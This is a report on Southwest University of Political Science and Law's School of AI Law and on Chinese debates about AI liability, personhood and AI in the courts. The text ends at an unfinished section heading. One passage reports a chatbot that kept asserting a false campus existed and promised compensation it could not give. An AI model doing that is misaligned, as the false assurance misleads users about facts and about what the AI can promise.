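# The School of Artificial Intelligence Law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law

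## The School's founding, its degrees and its place among Chinese AI law institutes

The School of Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能法学院) is part of Southwest University of Political Science and Law (SWUPL), a public university in Chongqing, in south-west China. It specialises in AI law, which covers the legal rules for AI systems and, in the term's broader Chinese sense, the use of AI in legal work. It was among the first law schools in China devoted to the subject.

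SWUPL is much older than the School. It grew out of a university department that opened in 1950 and became a separate college in 1953, when universities across the south-west merged their law departments into it. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Southwest University of Political Science and Law* (2026), a short official profile, lists more than 25,000 students and more than 2,000 staff. Law is the main subject, with separate schools for fields such as economic law and international law. According to 华龙网's *揭牌！西南政法大学涉外法治研究院、涉外法治学院正式成立* (2026), a report on a Chongqing news site, SWUPL opened another school on 19 September 2026 for "foreign-related rule of law" (涉外法治), the Chinese term for legal work that involves other countries. So SWUPL has more than once built a school around a theme of national policy.

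### The national plan of 2017

Much of the official interest in AI law goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan is dated 8 July, which China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), lists as the date of issue. The State Council made it public on 20 July, the date given in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level in AI by 2020, achieve a major breakthrough in basic AI theory by 2025 and lead the world by 2030.

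Lawyers had a small part in the State Council's plans for AI. The State Council wanted more study of AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and laws, regulations and ethical norms to deal with them. It supported smart courts, in which AI would help to collect evidence, analyse cases and read legal documents. It also proposed "AI + X" training, in which students combine AI with another subject, and law featured prominently. Researchers at the internet company Tencent highlighted the legal parts of these plans in Tencent Research Institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021), and concluded that legal education was "on the verge of transformation".

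The Education Ministry followed in April 2018 with an action plan for universities. According to the opening lines of *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry wrote the plan to carry out the State Council's. From then on, a law dean who wanted staff or money for AI could cite two central-government texts. The timing suggests that the School owes its existence to them, and its leaders' description of the training as "AI + X", with law as the X, supports that inference.

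### When the School opened, and whether it was first

Accounts differ on whether the School was founded in 2017 or 2018. According to one, SWUPL signed a founding agreement in December 2017 with iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition. This account is unconfirmed, as are the university's formal decision, any other founding partners and the name of the first dean. On 2 April 2025, Chen Liang was dean and Wang Xiao was secretary of the School's Communist Party committee, according to the law firm Guantao's notice about their visit, *西南政法大学人工智能法学院领导走访观韬武汉办公室深化校企合作共育法治人才* (观韬律师事务所, 2025).

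The missing date matters because the School has close rivals for the title of first. On 29 December 2017, Peking University Law School and the data-analytics company Gridsum opened a Legal AI Lab and Research Institute, which Gridsum (2017) said was meant to analyse, develop and apply AI across China's legal system. Cao (2018) reported in *Legal AI research center unveiled in Beijing* that its director, Zhang Shouwen, who was also the law school's dean, described it as a base for educating people in both law and AI. Tsinghua University's council approved an Institute for Studies on Artificial Intelligence and Law on 12 December 2018, and the institute opened three days later, according to Tsinghua University School of Law's *2018 Computational Law Forum in Tsinghua Law School* (2018).

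If the School was founded in December 2017, it and the Peking lab started at most a few weeks apart, and which came first depends on the exact day. If it was founded in 2018, the Peking lab came first and the School probably came before Tsinghua, which started near the end of that year.

Unlike the School, however, both rivals are research centres. A research centre's staff mostly hold posts elsewhere in the university. It may run seminars and help with teaching, but students enrol in and graduate from the law school or computer science department. A Chinese university school has its own dean, Party secretary and students, and some responsibility for whether those students find work. The School fits this description. Its leaders made the 2025 visit under an Education Ministry campaign that sends university heads to employers to find jobs for students. They used it to follow up on the School's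 graduates and ask what their careers implied for its teaching. 观韬律师事务所 compared this to after-sales service.

The comparison with Peking and Tsinghua is therefore consistent with the claim that this was China's first school of AI law. Whether it was the country's first AI law institution of any kind depends on a date that no one has established. The evidence supports only the description "among the first".

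Claims to be "first" mean little in this field, because their truth depends mostly on how narrowly the category is defined. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2020) described its Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law, which opened on 10 July 2020, as the first institution in China to focus on AI governance and related legal issues, although the Peking lab was by then two and a half years old. In November 2026 University of Science and Technology Beijing opened a school of science and technology law. *科技越跑越快 法治如何接棒* (2026), an article in China's main science newspaper, 科技日报, called it the country's first institution for teaching and research in that subject.

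### What AI law covers

At the opening of the Shanghai centre, the law professor Zheng Ge, one of its members, distinguished the "law of algorithms" from the "algorithm of law". The first uses law to regulate algorithms, for instance by requiring transparency or protecting data. The second uses AI to express legal rules and to reform the legal system. AI law in the broad Chinese sense includes both.

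Computational law and digital law are related to AI law but cover different subjects. Computational law, Tsinghua's chosen field, applies data and algorithms to legal problems, such as predicting prison sentences from past judgments, so it belongs to the "algorithm of law" side. Digital law concerns the rules for data and platforms, whether or not AI is involved. It covers a dispute over a shopping platform's customer records even if the records are kept in an ordinary spreadsheet. AI law covers questions such as who pays when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. In practice people switch between the labels. When a group of law faculties founded a federation for AI law education, Jiang Wei, who heads the China Law Society's research committee on internet and information law, predicted that the federation would lead research in *digital* law.

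The argument for making AI law a separate discipline rests largely on what ordinary law degrees leave out. In 法治日报's *【法治舆情】积极探索人工智能时代法治人才培养路径* (2026), a survey of expert opinion from China's main legal newspaper, Sun Haoliang of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Qu Maohui of Hunan University and others said that courses still centre on traditional theory and give AI too little room, and that students get few practical classes in using legal AI. They also said that training in professional ethics stays theoretical, and that teachers' own limited grasp of AI ethics makes it hard for them to teach students about conflicts between technology and legal values. In *人工智能时代法学研究的范式重构与转型应对*, 刘 (2026) argues that AI is also reshaping the methods of legal scholarship, and that legal education has to adapt.

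The objection is that existing branches of law already cover AI disputes, a view that China's highest court has recently supported. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI (the 2026 Supreme Court Opinions). China has no dedicated AI statute, so courts decide cases about cloned voices, invented facts in chatbot answers or algorithmic price discrimination under the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang explained that the Court kept to this approach, adapting existing rules to new settings and filling gaps in procedure rather than creating a separate set of rules. On that view, a lawyer with a cloned-voice case needs to know the law of personality rights, and a lawyer with a self-driving car crash needs to know product liability, the responsibility of producers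 and sellers for harm from defective products. A specialist in "AI law" might not know enough about either.

Sun criticizes law courses that neglect AI, and also explains guidance that leaves the existing branches of law unchanged. These positions are compatible, because judges still need to understand an AI system when they apply existing rules to it. The Court asks them to consider how autonomous and transparent the system is and whether its makers could technically have prevented the harm. The objection also has little force against the "algorithm of law" half of the subject, because building or checking a legal research tool was never a branch of law.

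It is still unclear whether the teaching needs a separate school. A few compulsory courses within an ordinary law degree would address most of the complaints about neglected content. The practical argument for a school is that it can hire its own staff and set a whole curriculum, while an AI course in a traditional faculty has to compete with contract and criminal law for teaching hours. That argument is reasonable, but settling the question would require comparing graduates from both kinds of programme.

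### Degrees and partners

In Chinese graduate education, "discipline" also has an administrative meaning. Universities award master's and doctoral degrees in broad fields, such as law, and in second-level disciplines, which are specialisms within those fields. SWUPL has had the right to award doctorates across the whole field of law since 2003, and a university with that right can add second-level disciplines on its own initiative. SWUPL can therefore offer graduate degrees in AI law without the state first recognising AI law as a field on a par with law.

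Little information is available about the School's programmes. Its partners' accounts mention students and graduates but don't specify whether it offers bachelor's, master's or doctoral degrees, or give the courses, the intake or the years of approval. Chen Liang told Guantao's lawyers that the School aimed to train people who know legal rules well and are familiar with digital technology.

SWUPL runs a joint bachelor's class in "law and cyberspace security" with Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Without a document linking the class to the School, this report treats it as a programme of SWUPL. 华龙网's *全国44支高校队伍同场竞技 共探人工智能时代复合型法治人才培养新路径* (2026) names the two universities as the class's hosts, but no particular school at SWUPL. In November 2026 Ai Xi, a student from the class, spoke for the contestants at the final of a national competition in AI law skills. The partner university's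 School of Cyberspace Security and Information Law, which has a department of digital law, organised the event. The SWUPL academic on the jury, Wu Feifei, came from the School of Economic Law.

The School's dealings with the law firm Guantao (观韬律师事务所) give a better idea of the practical side of its teaching. In April 2025 the School visited the firm's Wuhan office, whose managers said that the profession urgently needed people trained in both AI and law. The two sides reached what the firm called a preliminary consensus on a teaching base for AI law practice. The firm would give the School's students priority for internships and assign senior lawyers to mentor them. In return, the School would help the firm with research on data compliance (keeping a company's handling of data within the law) and the governance of algorithms. Chen also suggested developing legal technology products together.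 A preliminary consensus is not a signed contract, and the firm had its own reasons to present the visit warmly.

The School also appears in two national networks. It was one of twelve founders of the Global Federation for Artificial Intelligence Law Education, which held its founding conference in Guangzhou on 20 August, according to an undated notice from Wuhan University School of Law, *Law School joined the Global Federation for Artificial Intelligence Law Education*. The law schools of Renmin University of China, Fudan University and Zhejiang University were also founders, but those of Peking and Tsinghua were not. The first council had 66 members from China and abroad. Delegates approved a draft charter and chose a secretary-general, and speakers hoped for shared resources and staff exchanges. The School's membership is evidence that larger law faculties regarded it as a peer in this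 subject. The notice records no speech or office for the School, so what it did there is largely unclear.

The second network is newer and more practical. In June 2026, 92 universities and research institutes formed an alliance for AI legal training. The newspaper article *92家高校及科研院所联合成立高校人工智能法律实训联盟* (赵, 2026) lists the School first among the members, though that order proves little. SWUPL's vice-president Wang Huaiyong told the meeting that the alliance would help with scattered training resources and uneven course standards. The alliance also had a commercial side. The model classes at the launch used a training system from the legal AI company Xiaobaogong (小包公), whose founder, Wang Yanling, is a professor at the host university. Yan Hui, the SWUPL teacher who gave the model class in civil law, was deputy head of the university's legal technology institute, which is a different unit from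 the School.

### Other Chinese institutes

Tsinghua's institute is the clearest contrast with the School. Tsinghua's law school runs it with the computer science department, the school of software and the school of social sciences, so engineers were part of it from the start. People from Alibaba, Huawei and iFlytek attended its opening forum, as did a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, who hoped Tsinghua would act as a think tank for smart courts. Even if iFlytek did help to found the School, it was taking an interest in other universities' legal AI work within about a year.

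Sichuan University, in the province next to Chongqing, set up a "smart rule of law" discipline rather than a school or a single centre. The discipline joins law to mathematics, statistics, computer science, Chinese language and journalism. Its work starts with the courts and is meant to spread to the rest of the justice system, then to government under law generally. The university aimed to be one of three recognised national centres in the field by 2020 and among the world's top three by 2030. It wants the discipline to serve as a think tank and develop technology, with training students as a further aim. Renmin University of China made a narrower entry in May 2025, when it opened a Legal Technology and Social Governance Laboratory alongside a forum on AI and dispute resolution, according to the university's *The Forum on Artificial Intelligence and Dispute Resolution (2025)* (2025).

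For teaching, the most useful comparison is with Beijing Institute of Technology, which offers a double bachelor's programme in law and AI. 北京理工大学's *人工智能辅修专业（无学位）培养方案* (2024), the plan for a minor in AI within that project, shows how much technology such a student can be asked to learn. It has nine compulsory courses worth 26 credits, spread from the second semester to the sixth:

| Course | Credits |
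|---|---|
| C programming | 3 |
| Data structures and algorithm design | 5 |
| Introduction to AI | 2 |
| Databases | 2 |
| Machine learning | 3 |
| Operating systems | 3 |
| Natural language processing | 3 |
| Big data processing | 2 |
| Deep learning | 3 |

The 26-credit programme includes no law, which the students learn in their main degree. Its stated goal is for them to be able to solve AI problems related to their main subject independently, which is much more than the familiarity with digital technology that Chen Liang described. Someone who completes it could help build a legal AI system, while the School's stated aim is closer to training a lawyer who can advise the company that builds one.

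Most of the newcomers of 2026 fall on the School's side of that line. 刘 (2026) reported in *中国传媒大学首设人工智能治理方向法律硕士，首批计划招生10人* that Communication University of China will admit its first students to a law master's track in AI governance in 2027, with ten places planned. The track belongs to the university's school of cultural industries management, where more than ten teachers already work on AI law and policy. It concentrates on the media, covering labels for synthetic content, recommendation algorithms, copyright in AI output and false information. Zhang Hongsheng, the school's dean, said that the internet had been allowed to grow chaotic before anyone governed it, and that AI was too dangerous for the same approach. The new school at University of Science and Technology Beijing is closer in form to the School because it is also a full school, but it covers the law of science and technology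 as a whole.

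## Who answers for harm done by AI, and whether AI can be a legal person

When an AI system injures someone, a court has to decide who pays. This could be the person using the system, the company offering it or the company that developed it. Some scholars would add the system itself, which could pay only if it had legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties.

Zheng Zhifeng of SWUPL has written about AI liability and translated *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019), an American book by John Frank Weaver on the legal status of robots. His publications list affiliations at SWUPL other than the School. A journal extract from the translation describes him as a lecturer in the Civil and Commercial Law School and head of a centre for self-driving law at an AI law research institute. Of two papers from 2024, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, on product liability, lists him under the Civil and Commercial Law School,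 and *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, on liability for AI in use, lists him under SWUPL's Institute of Science and Technology Law. Chen Liang, the School's dean, and his colleagues may have published on the same questions, but Zheng's papers are not evidence of their views.

### Three claims about personhood

The most ambitious claim is that AI has the qualities of a person. Its premises are that the law recognises humans because they can understand, choose and act on their own decisions, and that some machines can do the same or soon will. Critics usually dispute the second premise. Wang Zhixiang, a criminal lawyer at Beijing Normal University, told 法治日报 that AI cannot form a free will and is a tool built from human knowledge, so it cannot bear criminal responsibility. A defender can reply that this describes only today's machines. Shi Guanbin's *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019) opens with a future one, the robot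 in the American film *Bicentennial Man*, which grows steadily more human until the authorities declare it human. But Shi, then at Hainan University, bases his own case on practical grounds.

Shi argues that the law could give AI a limited status because it would be useful, as it does with companies. A company has no mind either, but the law treats it as a person so that it can own property, sign contracts and pay its debts. He sees no objection in principle to doing the same for AI, because it would not contradict the nature of legal capacity, degrade human beings or offend ethics. An AI could start with a compulsory insurance fund to pay victims, as a company starts with registered capital. The decision then depends on weighing the benefits and harms to humans.

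Weaver, who practises law in New Hampshire, reaches a similar position by elimination. He separates AI meant for people's convenience from AI meant to improve their performance at work, and holds that people have a duty to supervise only the second kind. He argues that if the supervisor was not at fault, nobody else who dealt with the machine caused the harm, and the product had no defect, the best solution is to make the AI liable for its own wrongs, backed by insurance or a reserve fund. He thinks this would reflect the real cause of the accident, compensate victims quickly and leave manufacturers freer to innovate. Zheng translated this argument but doesn't necessarily accept it. *论智能汽车侵权责任立法* (2019), by Xu Zhongyuan of Central South University, proposes a liability law for smart cars based on an "instrumental personality". Judging by that term, the proposal also belongs with the practical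 claim.

The main objection to the practical claim is that if the law can make somebody buy insurance for an AI, it can order the insurer to pay the victim without creating a new legal person. A poorly funded AI "person" might also shield its maker from liability, as a company with little capital can shield its owners. Weaver would reply that blaming the maker for an accident it could not have prevented is inaccurate and discourages innovation. Shi concedes more, saying that personhood is not urgent while existing law can still solve the problems, but that scholars should work out the theory in case legislators need it later. His position seems right, and it leaves little reason to change the law now.

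The remaining claim is that AI is always an object in law. In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (2020), Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng of Zhengzhou University argue that AI lacks the elements of a civil subject and is therefore still a product. This view has difficulty with Weaver's leftover case, where nobody was careless and nobody can find a defect, so the victim gets nothing. They propose strengthening product liability by making designers liable without fault, moving the burden of proof for design defects from the victim to the other side, and adding ethical norms to the test for a defect. These changes would help victims who cannot prove a defect that exists, but not victims of an accident with no defect. Strict liability could cover that case without making the machine a person.

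In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), Liu Yanhong doubted that much of this literature was worth writing, complaining of "false problems" and arbitrary pairings of AI with law. She noted that criminal law papers on AI had multiplied since 2017, perhaps because of the State Council's plan, and that AI's own criminal responsibility had become the most eye-catching topic. Her criticism is fair when applied to the debate about robot minds, but less fair when applied to narrower questions of status, because within seven years a Chinese court had to decide whether a chatbot could make a promise.

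### A car, a pedestrian and a software update

For now the law asks which human or company must pay, and the answer depends on the type of liability.

Fault liability is the general rule. The claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take due care or meant the harm, and that this caused the injury. In a variant called presumed fault, the defendant must prove that it took care. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only the injury and its cause, and the defendant pays even if it took care. Product liability is strict for the manufacturer in the sense that even a careful manufacturer pays, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

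Suppose a car receives a software update overnight. The next morning its automated system is driving, fails to recognise a woman on a crossing and hits her. The Chinese government approved the country's first two models of this kind, with "level 3" automation, on 15 December 2025 for trials in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, according to 法治日报. At level 3 the system drives under set conditions and alerts a human to take over when it cannot cope. The much more common level 2 systems only assist a driver, who stays in charge.

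If the pedestrian relies on fault, she might sue the person in the driver's seat, but that person may have done nothing wrong unless they ignored a request to take over. She might instead accuse the manufacturer of testing the update carelessly, but the company holds the evidence for that.

Chinese traffic law already makes this easier for her. Tian Yongwei, a lawyer from Inner Mongolia, summarised the rules in the same article. If the pedestrian was not at fault, the motor vehicle's side pays in full. If she was, it pays less. If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays at most 10 percent. Compulsory insurance pays first, then commercial insurance, then the responsible person. As Tian states them, these rules give no clear answer when neither side was at fault, because the pedestrian should recover in full but the vehicle's side should pay no more than 10 percent. This could easily happen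 in an accident caused only by software.

Under strict liability, she would have to show only that the car hit her under automated control and that she was hurt, so nobody would need to examine the update. Zheng proposes this rule for high-risk AI, so it would cover this case if the law classed self-driving cars as high-risk.

Under product liability, the pedestrian has to show that the update left the car defective, for example because the car no longer recognised people on crossings. The manufacturer may answer that the defect arose after the car was sold, or that nobody could have discovered the danger given the science of the time. In his paper on product liability, Zheng argues that the first defence has to take account of products that keep learning and receiving upgrades. He would limit the second defence according to how risky the AI is, and would require producers to keep monitoring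 their products after release. He also wants courts to presume causation in suitable cases, so the pedestrian would not have to trace the crash to a particular piece of code.

The 2026 Supreme Court Opinions apply the existing traffic and product rules to such cars. According to the drafters' commentary, reported by 第一财经 in *读懂最高法新规* (2026), a court first decides how much each party to the accident owes under traffic law, then decides who on each side finally bears the cost, under product liability or ordinary fault. The court can order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records where these are needed to find the cause. This may matter more to the pedestrian than any change in the liability rule, because the records show what the system detected and when it signalled for human help.

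The answer changes if the car only assists its driver. If the driver was asleep and the system failed to sound an alarm, the pedestrian can sue both the driver and the manufacturer. Each pays according to its share, or half if the court cannot determine the shares. The commentary presents this as a help to victims when the driver is poor and the insurance too small, but a manufacturer that owes 30 percent does not have to cover the driver's 70 percent. The Opinions have no such rule for fully automated driving. Zhang Li, the law dean at China University of Political Science and Law, told 第一财经 that a fully automated car has no driver, though people in the car might still have some duty to supervise it.

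Legislators are moving towards assigning responsibility by whether the driver or the automated system was in control. *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究* (2025), a comparison of local regulations, favours ordinary traffic liability when the system was off and, in principle, product liability when it was on. A national draft of August 2026 similarly would make the manufacturer or importer answer for traffic violations committed while automated driving is active, as 每日经济新闻 reported in *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026). That provision covers penalties and does not settle who compensates an injured pedestrian.

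### Why a chatbot's false statement is harder

A false sentence from a chatbot may be neither a product, as a car plainly is, nor an injury, as a broken leg is. No employee wrote it, and the company may be unable to predict it. The harm may also depend on whether the reader believed it.

浙江法治报 (2026) reported that a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025 and received inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot still answered that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if that was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's admissions information, the chatbot's reply acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. The company argued that it had taken due care, that the conversation did not express the company's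 intention and that Liang had suffered no real loss.

The court held that an AI has no civil status and so cannot make a promise. It also held that the AI could not be the company's messenger, agent or representative, so the company had not promised anything either. This reasoning applies the "always an object" position to a real dispute and defeats the claim to the 100,000 yuan. It leaves open whether the company was careless in letting the chatbot mislead people.

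Courts have answered that second question differently. 人民法院报, the courts' own newspaper, mentions in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that the provider was not held liable in China's first case about an AI "hallucination" (an invented fact), while another provider was held liable after its AI made up a criminal charge. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, also observes that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes on harm from AI.

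The Supreme Court applies a notice rule to false statements about people. If a chatbot's output damages someone's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider with initial evidence and their real identity. A provider that fails to take timely action, such as stopping the output, is liable for the harm. A user who maliciously prompts the system to produce the content is also liable. The drafters borrowed this from the rule for internet platforms, and 人民法院报 adds that courts may hold a provider liable without notice if the infringement was obvious.

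The borrowed rule fits chatbots imperfectly. A platform can delete an uploaded post, but a chatbot may repeat the same falsehood in different words. The rule also covers personal rights such as reputation, and Liang was misinformed rather than defamed, so a user in that position still has to prove fault and an actual loss.

### How Zheng's proposals compare with the Court's guidance

Article 3 of the Opinions applies fault-based liability unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumed fault. Courts consider the AI system's autonomy and transparency, how and where it was used, and how serious and widespread the risk was. They also consider what its makers could technically have prevented, what precautions developers and providers took, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. In Liang's case, a court might ask whether the provider could have checked answers against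 official admissions pages, and how easily a user could have done so.

Zheng would start from the level of risk instead. The table compares the two approaches. For high-risk services, chatbot output and defects, the right-hand column follows the interpretation of the Opinions that Sun Haoliang gave in 法治日报.

| Question | Zheng's 2024 papers | 2026 Supreme Court Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Strict liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited risk, fault for low risk | Fault, unless a statute says otherwise |
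| High-risk services, such as medical AI | Strict liability | Fault, with a higher duty of care |
| Chatbot output | Can sometimes count as a product | Fault in principle; product liability is for AI in physical goods |
| Judging a defect | Product descriptions, effects of other products, self-learning, upgrades | Nature and purpose, self-learning, the user's degree of control |

Zheng's proposal and the Opinions differ most on high-risk services. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, Zheng's rule would compensate the patient without an inquiry into the company's conduct. Under the Opinions, the patient must show that the company fell short of a demanding standard. Sun explains this requirement by saying that heavier liability might hold back innovation. Zheng argues that strict liability compensates victims fully and spreads the risks of the technology fairly. The choice depends partly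 on how often patients could prove fault, but neither Sun nor Zheng gives figures on this.

Zheng also thinks that developers should not be the first target of lawsuits, and that "provider" and "user" need separate definitions for products and for services. He wants "one-stop" compensation, so that victims do not have to trace the chain of companies behind a system.

The disagreement doesn't mean that the Court rejected Zheng's ideas, because he was writing about a future AI statute, for which the Scholars' Draft has its own liability articles, while the Court had to work with the statutes in force. The overlap on self-learning doesn't show that he influenced the Court, either. 人民法院报 reported that the drafters consulted courts, companies, scholars and government departments, but it didn't name any scholars.

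Making fault the default also has a practical weakness. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University who broadly welcomes the Opinions, argues in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that it is still unclear what standard courts should use to find fault when AI infringes someone's rights. With a list of factors, a judge knows what to consider but not how much weight to give each one. Two courts could weigh the same chatbot's autonomy and safeguards differently and both follow article 3.

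### AI agents and criminal responsibility

The question of personhood arises again in criminal law, because a system that acts with little supervision may do something its user never ordered. Chen Wei, a professor in SWUPL's Law School, which is separate from the School, discussed this with 法治日报 in July 2026. He considers AI agents more than simple extensions of a tool because they can operate with some independence, but says that for the foreseeable future they do not qualify to bear responsibility themselves, so it stays with people and organisations.

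Chen would divide responsibility by how much each party contributed to the harm. Developers come first because they control the algorithms and training data. Platforms and owners who neglect their duty to supervise would usually answer for negligence, with lighter sentences. A user who gives a fixed command would bear full responsibility for the result. If the user lets the AI interact freely and it goes beyond the command, Chen would hold the user responsible for foreseeable harm and punish them more leniently for the rest. This last rule is unclear, since even a lighter punishment for unforeseeable harm implies some guilt for it.

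He sees no need to rebuild criminal law, but he wants to refine its test of causation, which traditionally establishes whether an act caused a result but not how much it contributed. He would also make safety assessments and algorithm registration compulsory, and reserve prosecution for serious breaches that do major harm.

The Supreme Court has made one case a national guide for judges on the principle that an assisted-driving system does not replace the driver, so the driver cannot shift the blame to software. In the September 2025 case, which 第一财经 described, a drunk man used a device to defeat the system's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while his car drove for twenty minutes. A court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

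## How the School's scholars approach AI in the courts

"Smart court" (智慧法院) is the official Chinese term for a court that runs its filing, hearings, case management and enforcement through digital systems, including AI. Liu Yanhong, who complained of "false problems" in AI law research, is more positive about smart courts. In *Practical Application and Prospects of AI Technology*, she credits the Supreme People's Court with remarkable progress and recommends newer tools, such as affective computing, which is meant to detect people's emotions.

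In *人工智能与事实认定*, Li Zheng of China University of Political Science and Law describes four levels of AI involvement, from looking up statutes to taking part in decisions. These can be reduced to three uses: handling files and transcripts, finding similar cases and drafting documents, and proposing an outcome.

The legal objections to file handling are fairly mild, because people can find and correct the mistakes. If speech recognition turns "I never borrowed it" into "I borrowed it", either side can check the recording. Searching and drafting raise more serious objections, because they shape what the judge considers, and a judge may never learn of a relevant case that the software left out. Software that proposes an outcome, such as a prison term, does part of a job that the law gives to the judge, and the defendant cannot ask it why four years is fairer than three. Li cites the American case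 of *Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court accepted the use of a software risk score in sentencing but said that the score could not be the deciding factor.

### Work at the School and elsewhere in SWUPL

There is no confirmed paper, laboratory or court project on judicial AI from the School itself. Gao Xiang (高翔) may have written a paper on legal knowledge graphs, which store legal rules and facts as linked items, for use in civil cases, but neither the paper nor Gao's unit is confirmed. The School may still have done such work, because the available accounts mostly credit SWUPL as a whole or its other units.

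The School's one confirmed link to AI in the courts is through teaching. It belongs to the legal training alliance founded in June 2026. 赵 reported that Wang Yong, a former president of Guangzhou's intermediate court, told the founding meeting that AI in the justice system depends on electronic case files and on judges who can use AI well. Wang wanted legal practitioners to be able to check AI's output and guard against its risks, as well as operate it.

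SWUPL's main research unit in this field is a smart justice engineering centre under the Education Ministry (智慧司法教育部工程研究中心), which the university has been building since October 2023. Its head, Huang Rui, is dean of SWUPL's Criminal Investigation School. According to 华龙网's *AI阅卷宗 探针查毒品 质谱验墨迹 硬核科创让证据“开口说话”* (2026), the centre has 12 laboratories and more than 20 patents. Much of its work is forensic, including detecting traces of drugs and telling inks apart.

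SWUPL also cooperates with Chongqing's courts at the university level. It has signed a framework agreement with the Chongqing High People's Court, and on 11 September 2026 the two held a campus event with the national courts' media group. They promoted the courts' case library and 法答网, a question-and-answer service on legal problems, and judges from a local court held a hearing in the university's mock courtroom. The report on the event in 人民法院报 mentioned neither AI nor the School.

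### How the case-file system works

The SWUPL project closest to court AI is for prosecutors rather than judges. Lin Wei, the university's president, leads it, and the partners include Wuhan University, Tongji University and several companies. Its launch meeting was on 12 September 2026, and prosecutors' offices in Chongqing, Guizhou and elsewhere are to demonstrate it. Lin told 华龙网 that an online fraud case can fill dozens of volumes, so prosecutors spend most of their energy turning pages.

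The system is meant to work as follows:

1. It splits up statements, bank records and chat logs, sorts them and places them on a timeline.
2. It links scattered facts into a chain of events.
3. It compares times and places across the evidence and marks contradictions in red, with the page number in the file.
4. Several AI agents look for suspects or offences that investigators missed.
5. It finds relevant statutes and similar cases and drafts a report, which the prosecutor checks and completes.

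Most of this is file handling and drafting. The search for missed suspects comes closer to proposing an outcome, because it suggests whom to charge.

The evidence that the case-file system works is one user's account. Zhang Lin, a prosecutor closely involved in the project, had a telecom fraud case with 32 volumes, which would normally take at least seven days to read. With the system's help, she finished checking them in two, and the case reached court a week early. Zhang took on the case in the first half of 2026, before the project's launch meeting, so she presumably used an early version. 华龙网 reported that the centre's drug-detection model was over 80 percent accurate in predicting new drug derivatives, but gave no accuracy figure for the case-file system. The time saved doesn't show how many contradictions the system missed. To find that out, prosecutors would have to read the same files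 with and without it.

### A loan dispute

A civil case needs a slightly different method because the law divides the burden of proof between the two sides. A knowledge graph can store that division in a form software can use. The example here shows the general technique, not a system known to come from the School.

Suppose a lender sues for the return of 50,000 yuan. Legal experts first split the rule on loans into the facts that each side must prove. This takes legal judgment as well as technical skill, since, as Wang Lei argues in *民法证据规范论*, rules on proof govern how a court arrives at the facts to which it then applies the law. The software next matches each document in the file to one of those facts. In loan cases the main documents are IOUs and transfer records, according to *民間借貸案件證明過程之分析* by Wu Xuli. The system then shows the judge what is missing:

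| Fact | Who must prove it | Evidence in the file | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides agreed on a loan | Lender | Signed IOU | Supported |
| The borrower received the money | Lender | None | Transfer record missing |
| The borrower repaid the loan | Borrower | Transfer of 20,000 yuan to the lender, with no note | Partly supported |

The judge can now ask the lender for a bank record before the hearing. But the display counts the IOU as support merely because it is in the file. 华龙网 described a case in which a defendant denied signing an IOU, and SWUPL's forensic centre tested the ink with a mass spectrometer. The ink did not match the date on the paper, and the claimant admitted tampering with the signature. Wu wants judges to use logic and experience to weigh all the evidence together, which a checklist can't do.

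### Opacity, bias and deference

The debate over such systems in China began before the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. In February of that year, Shanghai's high court took on a system for criminal cases called "206". The court worked with the police, prosecutors and iFlytek, the company that may have helped to found the School. The system checks evidence for flaws and contradictions, finds similar cases and suggests sentences for reference. In *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, the court's president, Cui (2017), argued that AI would give judges a common standard and reduce favouritism, because it has no material desires or emotional ties.

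That is a reasonable argument about corrupt or inconsistent judges, but it doesn't address bias in the judgments the system learns from. If past courts punished migrant workers more heavily than locals for the same theft, a system trained on their judgments could recommend heavier sentences for migrants, and a common standard would then spread the bias. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warns in *人工智能时代的法律议论* that judicial AI can encourage algorithmic discrimination and reduce legal argument to a formality. He wants systems that leave room for interpretation and are trained under the supervision of legal experts.

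Opacity makes such bias harder to challenge. In *司法人工智能：风险、定位与法律规制* (2022), a study of the 206 system, Liu Zifan of Guilin University of Electronic Science and Technology calls for courts to disclose their algorithms. A list of the cases and statutes that the system showed the judge would probably help a defendant more. Liu Zifan also objects that AI upsets the balance between prosecution and defence by strengthening the authorities, and proposes AI that helps the parties too. The objection applies at least as strongly to SWUPL's case-file system, which helps prosecutors get through 32 volumes faster but leaves defence lawyers to read them unaided.

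Some scholars think a division of labour can deal with these problems. Zheng Yushuang, in *人工智能嵌入法治* (2024), considers cooperation between people and machines the best prospect for smart justice. Ma Changshan, who is more cautious, argues in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* that AI can promote formal justice but can hardly achieve substantive justice in difficult cases, and that people therefore need remedies against algorithmic decisions. Neither scholar belongs to the School, and no reply from its staff to these objections is known.

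### Shenzhen's system as a test

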